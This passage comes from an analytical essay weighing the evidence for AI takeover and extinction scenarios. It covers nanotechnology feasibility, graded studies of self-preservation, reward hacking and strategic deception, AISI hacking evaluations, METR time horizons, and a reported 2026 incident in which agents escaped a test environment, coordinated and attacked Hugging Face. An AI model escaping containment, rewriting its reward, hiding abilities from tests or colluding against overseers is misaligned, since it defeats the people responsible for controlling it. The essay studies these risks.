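The law also assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, which is what people who expect fewer trials dispute. Their view is easy to add. If better designs let the AI finish the non-thinking part *r* times faster, the fifteen-year project takes

15 × ((1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*s*) years.

If thinking makes up 60% of the work and becomes 100 times faster, halving the other work (*r* = 2) reduces the total from 6.1 years to 3.1. Laboratories that already use AI could provide evidence about *r* by recording whether they need fewer experiments to reach the same result. A report that AI helps them plan experiments faster would be evidence only about *s*.

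Binder's figures suggest that physics alone often imposes only short delays. Refining copper takes about a week, because a stronger current would spoil the metal, and a batch of aluminium takes about a day. Much of the time that factories now take to build is therefore probably due to scheduling, transport and labour shortages, which robots and better planning could reduce. But people already know how to refine copper. With a new technology, it also takes time to find out what works, and Binder's list of industrial processes doesn't measure that.

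Binder makes a similar calculation about jobs that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. Amdahl's law gives the same limit of 20 when *p* is 95% and thinking takes no time. But although extra workers can help assemble more robots, they can't make a year-long test finish sooner. His argument therefore works better for expanding a known industry than for inventing a new one.

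### Predicting a stronger player

Vingean uncertainty also affects all these estimates, because a superintelligence might find a route that no human engineer would think of, just as a chess grandmaster finds moves that a beginner can't predict.

Physics lets us predict some limits on an AI, just as a beginner who knows the rules of chess can predict that no grandmaster will deliver checkmate on the first move. In Binder's design, making the materials with the least energy that thermodynamics allows would reduce the payback time from 10.4 days to 3.4. No AI, however intelligent, could reduce it further without changing the design. But an AI might well change the design, and the limit doesn't cover designs that nobody has considered. Binder says he can't rule out doubling times of several days for a form of nanotechnology that did all its work locally and needed no long power lines.

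Denain and Ho of Epoch AI treat what human-level AIs could achieve as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve. They note that people already reason this way about the economy. Because people can't model a superintelligence, they ask what would happen if AI merely matched human abilities, and often conclude that world output could grow by more than 30% a year.

The lower bound holds only if the smarter AIs are at least as good as the human-level ones at everything the project needs. Denain and Ho assume AIs that match top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but they acknowledge that real abilities may be uneven. A system could be better than every physicist at theory but worse than a good technician at working out why an instrument keeps failing. Such a system might be called superintelligent and still take longer to finish the project than a billion ordinary experts.

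If human-level AIs would need six years to build a weapon because each round of tests takes a year, someone who thinks a superintelligence could do it in six months has to explain which tests it would skip and how it would know their results. They could start with evidence that AI systems can already predict the results of comparable tests, but they can't explain this by analogy to chess grandmasters.

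## A worked case: molecular nanotechnology

In the best-known scenario of this kind, from Yudkowsky, a superintelligence designs self-copying machines about the size of bacteria, gets them built, and uses them to kill everyone at once. For this to be feasible, physics must allow such machines, and a superintelligence must be able to develop them before people stop it.

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a "lower bound" because he thinks a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. His name for the machines, "diamondoid bacteria", sounds like an established scientific term but isn't one. According to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), the phrase seems to go back to a tweet of September 2021. The author, a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale, also looked into the real research behind the name.

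### Building with single molecules

That research began with the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular nanotechnology in 1981 and worked it out in his books *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally mix ingredients and let the molecules bump into each other at random. Drexler wanted to use mechanosynthesis, in which a tool holds a reactive molecule, presses it against a chosen spot until it bonds, and then pulls away. A computer could repeat this step to build an object a few atoms at a time.

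Many such tools working together would make a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk, take in electricity and a simple gas such as propane, and turn out products made of diamond or similarly stiff materials. One of those products could be another nanofactory. Drexler expects the tools to work very fast, because a moving part a million times smaller can move a million times as often. He thinks each could carry out about a million reactions a second. If each reaction added two atoms, a single tool could place the atoms of a billion-atom machine in

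1,000,000,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 500 seconds,

or a little over eight minutes.

Drexler warned in 1986 that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth. People came to call the worst case "grey goo", in which the machines escape and turn everything around them into copies of themselves. He later stressed that manufacturing did not need self-copying machines. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* cites a 2004 paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix set out the advantages of desktop nanofactories over microscopic self-copying machines.

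Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires a free-living machine that can copy itself, which is harder to build than a nanofactory. A factory on a desk gets its power, cooling and purified gas from outside. A free-living machine would have to collect its own energy and raw materials, keep dirt and moisture away from its tools, and carry everything it needed to build a copy. People could have working nanofactories for years without being able to make a free-living machine.

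### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, thought Drexler's machines were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men argued about it. Smalley's best-known objection was that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. A reaction involves many atoms, and since the fingers would be made of atoms too, there would be no room for enough fingers to control them all. The atoms would also bond to the fingers and not come off.

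Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. A tool only has to position the molecule, because the atoms inside it stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without gripping atoms one by one.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Known enzymes work in water, he wrote, and biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. An assembler that used enzymes could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and one that didn't would need a chemistry nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would keep reactive molecules apart until it was time to bring them together, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or make something else.

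In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, and Smalley mostly dropped it when he moved on to enzymes. But they couldn't establish by letter how many reactions belonged on Smalley's list, because someone had to try the reactions to find out.

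The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) came to much the same conclusion. Congress had asked the council, part of the US National Academies, whether manufacturers could use molecules that assemble themselves. Its committee said they could for simple materials and devices. On the harder question of factories like Drexler's, it found that his calculations used accepted science but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. The committee pointed out that a calculation may show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments.

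The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to modern studies of space elevators. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

### What happened when people tried

In 2000, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started what became the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex parts, run huge numbers of tools in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

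Almost everything the project published was theory. titotal examines one paper that simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but pulling the tool away tended to pull the atoms off too, because that took less energy than leaving them behind. The better of two designs left them in place only one time in five. A later paper reported success every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The first paper also reported that two of the tools would fuse if their tips met, which would be a problem in a factory that needs millions of them side by side.

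Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had got involved by criticising the idea, led the only experimental team that took part. His team began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with a few poor images of the surface. Without better images, they could not have told whether they had placed an atom.

Moriarty told titotal that maintaining the microscope's tip caused much of the trouble. On silicon, researchers can often restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team moved to silicon, where the work went much better, and made a tiny switch that a tip could flip by mechanical force. As of 2023, titotal had found no sign that the collaboration had ever deposited a few carbon atoms on diamond.

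This is a good example of a delay that more theory would probably not have prevented. But the Nanofactory Collaboration was also tiny. It valued its members' time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, which comes to

7 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = $3.8 million

over ten years. Its failure shows that the problem is not easy, but it is weak evidence about what thousands of well-equipped researchers could do.

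### Whether an AI could do it quickly

titotal guessed that, at the pace of research in 2023, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty said we were "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Earlier forecasts by supporters had been far too optimistic. Yudkowsky, for example, guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

Machine learning could speed up parts of the work. titotal expected it to make some simulations faster, letting projects examine more materials. Moriarty has suggested using it to interpret microscope images, improve tips and position atoms. Neither use would remove bottlenecks such as preparing samples. These forecasts covered only the following decade or so and assumed that AI would not suddenly become vastly more capable.

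Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, objected that this missed the important case. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce the technology in our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, and the two compared guesses.

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material is possible in principle | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
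| Something self-copying and more impressive than existing microbes is possible in some material | 95% | Above 95% |
| A million superintelligences could build something like a nanofactory within a few years | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed more than the second row shows. Kokotajlo had in mind a machine far more versatile than any living thing, while titotal had no idea how far beyond microbes such machines could go. Both doubted that the first successful design would use diamond. Kokotajlo put the probability at 5%, reasoning that another material would probably be good enough and much easier to work with.

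They disagreed mainly about how quickly an AI could get laboratory work done. titotal argued that an AI working in secret would have to work at human speed if it relied on human technicians. To replace them, it would first need people to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought people could work much faster if AIs directed every movement, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two. But he was imagining AIs that controlled an obedient country, and he did not assume secrecy. titotal replied that some of the AIs would betray the others and that somebody in the country would raise the alarm.

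Kokotajlo's version starts with an AI that already commands a country, so it doesn't explain how the AI got much of the power it would need to take over. He also said that his 50% was essentially made up and that, as far as he could tell, titotal's numbers were too. Both sets of numbers are useful mainly for showing where he and titotal disagree.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

This line of research is active again, though titotal described it as "fairly dead" in 2023. Since then, CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, has reported several steps that the old collaboration never reached, though on silicon instead of diamond. The Canadian government has paid for part of the work.

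The company's microscope inverts the usual arrangement, in which a sharp metal tip scans a surface. Tall molecules stand on one piece of silicon, and a second piece with a flat end comes down towards them. Each molecule both images the flat surface and delivers a pair of carbon atoms to it. The exact shape of a metal tip is hard to control, but chemists make the molecules in bulk, so they all have the same structure.

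Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, first removed hydrogen atoms from the surface where they wanted to place carbon. They then brought the surface and tool together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed, and pulled them apart. The carbon ended up in the right place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X, and made a chain of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair to one already on the surface. Nobody had reported such a chain on silicon before.

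Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used silicon without the hydrogen layer and had less control. Their tool deposited its carbon in only 54% of attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. They then designed a tool to remove silicon atoms, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They used it to carve an L shape about ten atoms in size and, in another case, to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step.

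These results count against the broadest form of Smalley's objection. He doubted that anyone could do such chemistry with "only dry surfaces and a vacuum", and he expected simple pushing to give the wrong product most of the time. In Cowie's experiments, pushing gave the right product nine times out of ten. Smalley's narrower prediction still stands, since only a few reactions are known to be reliable.

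These results also bear on how much thinking can replace experiments. Blue and colleagues chose the new tool because calculated bond strengths suggested it would tend to remove silicon, and it did. For the original tool, the two bonds that might break were too close in strength for the calculation to show which would. If anything, it suggested that the tool would take its carbon back, but on the prepared surface the carbon nearly always stayed. A more detailed simulation by Cowie and colleagues matched this result. So the researchers could rely on calculated bond strengths when the difference was large, but needed the experiment when it was small.

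The distance to a nanofactory is still enormous. Cowie's team built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps with different success rates. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all four right is

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 70%.

Building a billion-atom machine two atoms at a time would take 500 million placements. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a tool could fail only about once in 700 million placements, compared with once in 15 in the new results. A real factory would not have to be perfect, because it could discard bad parts and correct some errors. But the National Research Council warned in 2006 that errors add up as a product gets more complex.

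The team worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero and used a fresh tool molecule for each placement. Nothing in the experiments copies itself or makes its own tools. Both papers are preprints by people who work or have worked for the company, which wants to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues have not made their data public. The company has shown a version of the first stage of the old four-stage plan, in an easier material. The first detailed account of an experimental route to the last stage came out only in 2025, according to the Nanofactory Collaboration.

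### The argument from living cells

People who take the scenario seriously point out that tiny self-copying machines already exist. A bacterium gathers its own energy and materials, and some kinds can double in number in 20 minutes. Such machines are therefore physically possible, and Drexler used the same argument against Smalley.

The argument is weaker for machines made of diamond. Cells work in water, with flexible proteins that change shape as they grip and release other molecules. Yudkowsky thinks stiffer machines could outperform proteins, and that evolution never produced any because it can only reach designs through small changes that each survive. That may be true, but it only explains why diamond machines might be possible despite their absence from nature, and isn't evidence that they are possible. Some critics think enzymes work because they are flexible, so a stiff replacement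 would lose the abilities it was meant to improve on. Others argue that a microscopic machine could not keep a vacuum inside while taking in materials from its surroundings.

An AI might start with proteins instead. Drexler recommended this approach in 2003, using molecules that assemble themselves to make simple machines in liquid, then using those machines to build better ones. The National Research Council also reported that many biotechnologists expected modified biological systems to become the basis of future manufacturing. By then, researchers had fitted a natural protein motor with a chemical switch. Progress has been faster here than with diamond. titotal calls DNA-based machines the most promising area and mentions one that targeted tumours in mice.

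This reply is good, but it changes the scenario. If proteins are only the first stage, the AI still has to get from soft machines that work in water to hard ones that work without it. titotal doubts that a wobbling protein would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does, or that it would stop two tools from sticking together. If the AI uses only biology, its weapon is an engineered organism, which could be extremely dangerous but belongs with the diseases in RAND's study.

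### What is left if this route fails

Defenders of the scenario also say that it was only ever an example. They argue that if a superintelligence can't build these machines, it will do something else, so showing that the machines are impractical does not show that people are safe.

Some of titotal's readers argued about this using the analogy of a ship. Suppose someone says it will sink because the boilers are about to explode, and an engineer finds nothing wrong with them. One reader thought that anyone who had believed the warning should now worry at least a little less. Another replied that the real warning was about a saboteur on board, and that the boilers were just one thing he might attack. The first reader answered that if the ten most obvious ways to sink the ship all turned out to be impossible, everyone would feel safer, so ruling out one should provide some reassurance.

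The first reader is right, but how much that should matter depends on why someone was worried. It undermines most of the argument for someone who was persuaded by the nanomachines themselves, but only one illustration for someone who expects a superintelligence to win because it will be far better at strategy than we are. Calling the scenario a lower bound on an AI's abilities doesn't answer the objection, because it is a lower bound only if the AI could actually carry it out.

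The evidence doesn't rule out this route. Self-copying molecular machines of some kind are clearly possible, and people have begun to place atoms reliably on one surface. But nobody knows whether a free-living machine made of diamond could work, or how many experiments an AI could skip in developing one.

The result matters more for extinction than for takeover in general. Karnofsky's AIs use servers, money and human helpers, and an AI that people have already put in charge of armies doesn't need nanotechnology. The two hardest parts of killing everyone are reaching the last survivors and replacing the human workers who keep an AI's power stations running. Self-copying machines could do the first and might also do the second. Without such machines, an AI would have to wait for ordinary robots, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about how long that would take. Greater scepticism about nanotechnology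 should therefore lower someone's estimate of sudden extinction by more than their estimate of takeover.

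## Checking the required abilities against what AI systems have shown

Even a takeover without nanotechnology requires AI systems with particular abilities. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs have to earn money, break into computers, win over human helpers, copy themselves onto new machines and cooperate with one another, all without alarming anyone. An assessor can look for a test of each ability and note what the system did, how often it succeeded, and what the scenario requires that the test didn't cover.

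### Grading the evidence

Uuk and colleagues describe their 2026 paper as the first structured attempt to grade evidence of this kind. They define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which is a less demanding condition than takeover. They used earlier accounts of how this could happen to identify eight properties that a dangerous system would need, then graded 19 experimental studies of those properties.

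Some of the properties are abilities. Agency means planning and acting without supervision. A system capable of autonomous replication can copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. Persuasion has its ordinary meaning, and strategic deception means creating false beliefs to get a result. A system with situational awareness knows what it is and what is happening to it, including whether someone is testing it. The other properties are closer to tendencies. Self-preservation is resistance to being shut down. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere.

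Three authors rated every study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the experiment measures the property at all. For example, a model might seem to detect that it is being tested only because the test questions were in its training data. Content validity is whether the experiment covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. For each kind, the raters chose "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided.

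If a study receives any "insufficient" score, its evidence is "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" scores make the evidence strong, and fewer make it weak. A property is labelled "highly plausible" if the evidence for it is strong and "weakly plausible" if it is weak, with "implausible" replacing "plausible" when the evidence is against it. For example, Phuong and colleagues (2025) found that leading models failed tests of situational awareness. The raters gave that study two "reasonable" scores, so it counts as strong evidence against the property, the only strong result among all the studies. But two weaker studies pointed the other way, so the rules reduce the overall grade to "weakly implausible".

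| Property | Findings for / against | Grade | With stricter scoring | With more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
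| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible" too. The rating is a summary of the table, not a calculation, because nobody knows how the properties combine.

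These grades rate the evidence and are not probabilities. An ability that a system certainly has could still be graded "speculative" if the only experiment on it was a poor one. The grades are also old, because the search for studies ended in August 2025 and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

The grades don't separate the properties very well either, because about 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution". The notes on what each experiment left out are more informative. One study tested 16 models for self-preservation, but its scenarios made a harmful act the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the model may have just been solving the problem it was given. Another trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some then rewrote their own reward, which they hadn't been trained to do. This happened less than 1% of the time,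 but further training didn't eliminate it.

The study's eight properties only partly match what Karnofsky's scenario requires. He assumes the AIs want to take over, so the evidence on tendencies bears on that assumption, not on whether their plan would work. The plan needs hacking and cooperation between AIs, but neither is among the eight properties. The study also leaves out cases where people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, although Karnofsky now expects something like this.

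### Breaking into networks

The clearest progress since then has been in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test from April 2026 on a network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

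By May, a newer version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also took over a second network, based on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had done that before. But neither network had anyone defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports in December that two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12 and the other 11 out of 11, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in a row would happen only 5% of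 the time if the true success rate were

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%,

so the real rate on this network is probably higher than that.

How far the result extends to other networks is much less certain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network was small and had automatic protection software, but no security staff or real users. A configuration mistake also let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

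Other details make the result more worrying. Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", that the network took five months to build, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 for the newer model's attacks, an amount that an AI paying for its own computing could afford many times over.

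The AISI results are fairly good evidence that AIs could do the early hacking in Karnofsky's scenario, which is meant to gain money and computing power, since many businesses have weak security and an AI could choose its targets. They are much weaker evidence that AIs could hack armed forces with full-time defenders. The AIs in the scenario also have to stay hidden for months or years, and none of these tests measured whether a human defender would have noticed the attack.

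### Working for a long time without help

Breaking into a network takes hours or days, but setting up and running a secret headquarters would take far longer. METR measures how long a task AI can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. The model may finish much faster or slower.

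In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR, where she now works, estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released ten weeks earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need to complete them, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

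METR has since added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. Press accounts put the time horizon of the best models at about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Suppose this trend continued. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year is a fiftyfold increase, which would take

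log₂ 50 × 3.6 ≈ 20 months.

There are good reasons to doubt that the trend covers everything Karnofsky's AIs would have to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

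OpenAI's records of its own research support the same conclusion. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) now complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore fail about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's research, but they don't fail that often on METR's tasks until the work would take a person a week.

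In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right that real work is messier than METR's tasks. But OpenAI's staff may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in OpenAI's figures. Even in those figures, the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in well under a year.

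The effect of a 50% failure rate depends on what happens after a failure. Imagine a year-long plan made up of 50 week-long steps. If the AI notices each failure and can try again, it needs about 100 attempts on average, which is slow but possible. If any failure exposes the plan, the chance of completing it is

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵.

A program that doesn't work can be fixed, but a mistake made while bribing an official is usually harder to correct. The scenario therefore needs AIs that are reliable at the tasks where mistakes are hardest to notice or undo, and the evidence of reliability is weakest for those tasks.

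### Recruiting people and making copies

Uuk and colleagues assessed two experiments on persuasion, both with positive results. In a randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues (2025), models were more persuasive than the baseline. Benton and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could steer volunteers working under time pressure towards bad decisions. Neither experiment came close to testing recruitment, because the volunteers were cooperative and nobody asked them to break the law, keep a secret for years or act against their own interests.

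Karnofsky's AIs need to persuade only a small fraction of people, though. Someone who approaches a million strangers and wins over one in 10,000 has 100 helpers, so an average effect on ordinary volunteers doesn't show how many recruits an AI could find. But anyone approached could also report it, so a more relevant experiment would measure how many people report the approach for each one who agrees. Both studies also predate the models that solved Zero Energy, so they don't measure how persuasive current models are.

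The evidence on whether AI systems can replicate themselves is mixed. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Black and colleagues (2025) tested many of the separate skills involved and concluded that models still fell short. Both results could be true, because copying files to another computer is much easier than finding somewhere to run them, paying for it and avoiding detection. Neither team tested that whole sequence under realistic conditions. Better hacking would help with several of these steps, so the 2025 results may understate what newer models can do. But a model that can break into a network may still be unable to keep a copy of itself running there for a month.

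### Cooperating with other AIs

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about cooperation between AI agents. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats this as a sign that AI can now carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

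This shows that large numbers of AI agents can work together without anyone telling them to. But the agents all came from one company and were taking the same test, so the incident provides no evidence about coordination between AIs from different companies, where Karnofsky expects many of the obstacles. About 500 of the agents also stayed out of the attack, although some may never have had a chance to join. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. A years-long conspiracy to take over the world would require a far more durable common goal.

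### Doing without human workers

None of these tests involves physical work. A model that can break into the controls of a power station hasn't shown that it could keep the station running without people, as it would need to do to meet RAND's fourth requirement for extinction. The main evidence on this is still what Lee and Cotra cite in their dispute about robots. A suitable test would be to have machines run a small data centre or factory, with no physical help from people, and record how long it kept working.

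Some evidence from OpenAI bears on the other route to control, in which people hand over authority. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models, and most of the staff thought they were better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one was not at all sure that this would last.

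People can value a tool this highly without letting it make decisions, and AI researchers probably aren't typical workers. But these figures are more relevant to Karnofsky's infiltration scenario than any hacking score, because that scenario depends on people finding AI too useful to restrict. To see whether the scenario is happening more widely, an assessor could track which decisions AI can make without a person's approval in companies, governments and armies, and how easily people could go back to making those decisions themselves.

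### Whether incidents change the base rate

The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI systems did things that nobody had authorised. None of them was a takeover, so they add little to the base rate directly. Suppose an assessor counted five of them and used the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior as for inventions. The estimated chance that such an incident leads to a takeover would be

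0.5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 8%.

Almost all of that 8% comes from the prior. With 50 incidents, the estimate would fall to about 1%, so a company that reported every minor breach would make each one look safer while showing that breaches were common. Estimating how often AI systems overstep their authority also requires counting the times they could have done so but didn't, and companies don't usually publish that number.

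The incidents are more useful as evidence about particular steps. They show that an AI can break into another organisation's systems without instructions, which a sceptic could previously say had never happened. Steinhardt worried about AI partly because AI systems might learn to coordinate, and the Hugging Face attack is a recorded case of that. Attacks that people carry out with the help of AI should be counted separately. The Jakarta Post mentions recent ones against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These show that the tools work outside the laboratory, but not that an AI would use them on its own initiative.

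Several of the unauthorised actions also took place in tests that people had set up incorrectly. If a model is told to attack a simulated company and a setup error lets it reach a real one, it may have no way to tell them apart. Such incidents are therefore weaker evidence that the model was trying to escape. They are still evidence about containment, because the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario also need people to make mistakes. Zero Energy had a configuration error even though specialists had spent months building it. AISI had disconnected that test from the internet, so the error affected only the result.

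### What testing cannot reach

Tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, and a test that a model passes completely shows only the minimum it can do. By May 2026, the best models completed nearly all of AISI's longest hacking tasks, even though AISI had limited how much text they could process. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

Even a test that no model has maxed out may not measure how much better one model is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores can usually rank models correctly, but that a small rise in a score might reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, succeeding even occasionally would change the world, and raising the success rate after that would matter much less. Replication may be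 similar. If a thousand copies of a model try to escape, a success rate of 0.1% is enough to expect one escape.

A more basic problem is that nobody can responsibly test the most dangerous abilities in realistic conditions. To find out whether a model can survive on the open internet, researchers would have to release it there and try to shut it down, and if it survived, the test would have caused a disaster. They therefore use simulations, which score lower on external validity. None of the 19 studies scored "reasonable" on it. Uuk and colleagues conclude that there may be a limit to how good this evidence can get, and that a weak grade may reflect that limit rather than the absence of the ability. This is fair, but the same limit would apply if the ability didn't exist, so an assessor who can't run the decisive experiment has no reason to assume either result.

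In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but ask what a mathematical model would have to include to test the usual argument for it. They illustrate their method with the argument that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test this argument, however accurate it is in other ways.

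Similarly, a model for testing the extinction argument can't include a ready-made "harm" action, because part of the argument is that people's values are hard to define. The AI must be able to take apart nearly anything in the modelled world, and the model must include an outcome that represents extinction. It must also give the AI at least one way around its restrictions, such as working through other agents, copying itself, disabling the restriction, or using something the designers didn't know about. In the paper's example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle could talk a person into helping, build a second robot, or rub out the chalk.

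Each requirement makes the model more complicated. The real world meets all of them, but nobody can calculate an AI's best strategy there. Simple games allow the calculation but leave out features the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that AI could pose a real danger of extinction that current scientific methods can't detect.

They haven't proved this. Their list shows what a useful model must contain, and they only conjecture that any such model would be too complex to analyse. Their argument also concerns AIs with unlimited power to pursue a goal, which Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require. They allow that researchers might make progress by splitting the problem into parts and studying each with a simpler model, much as assessors test hacking, persuasion and replication separately. But studying the parts separately may miss ways that abilities reinforce one another.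 A model that can recognise a test could hide its other abilities during it, and one that can hack into a bank has less need to persuade people to lend it money.

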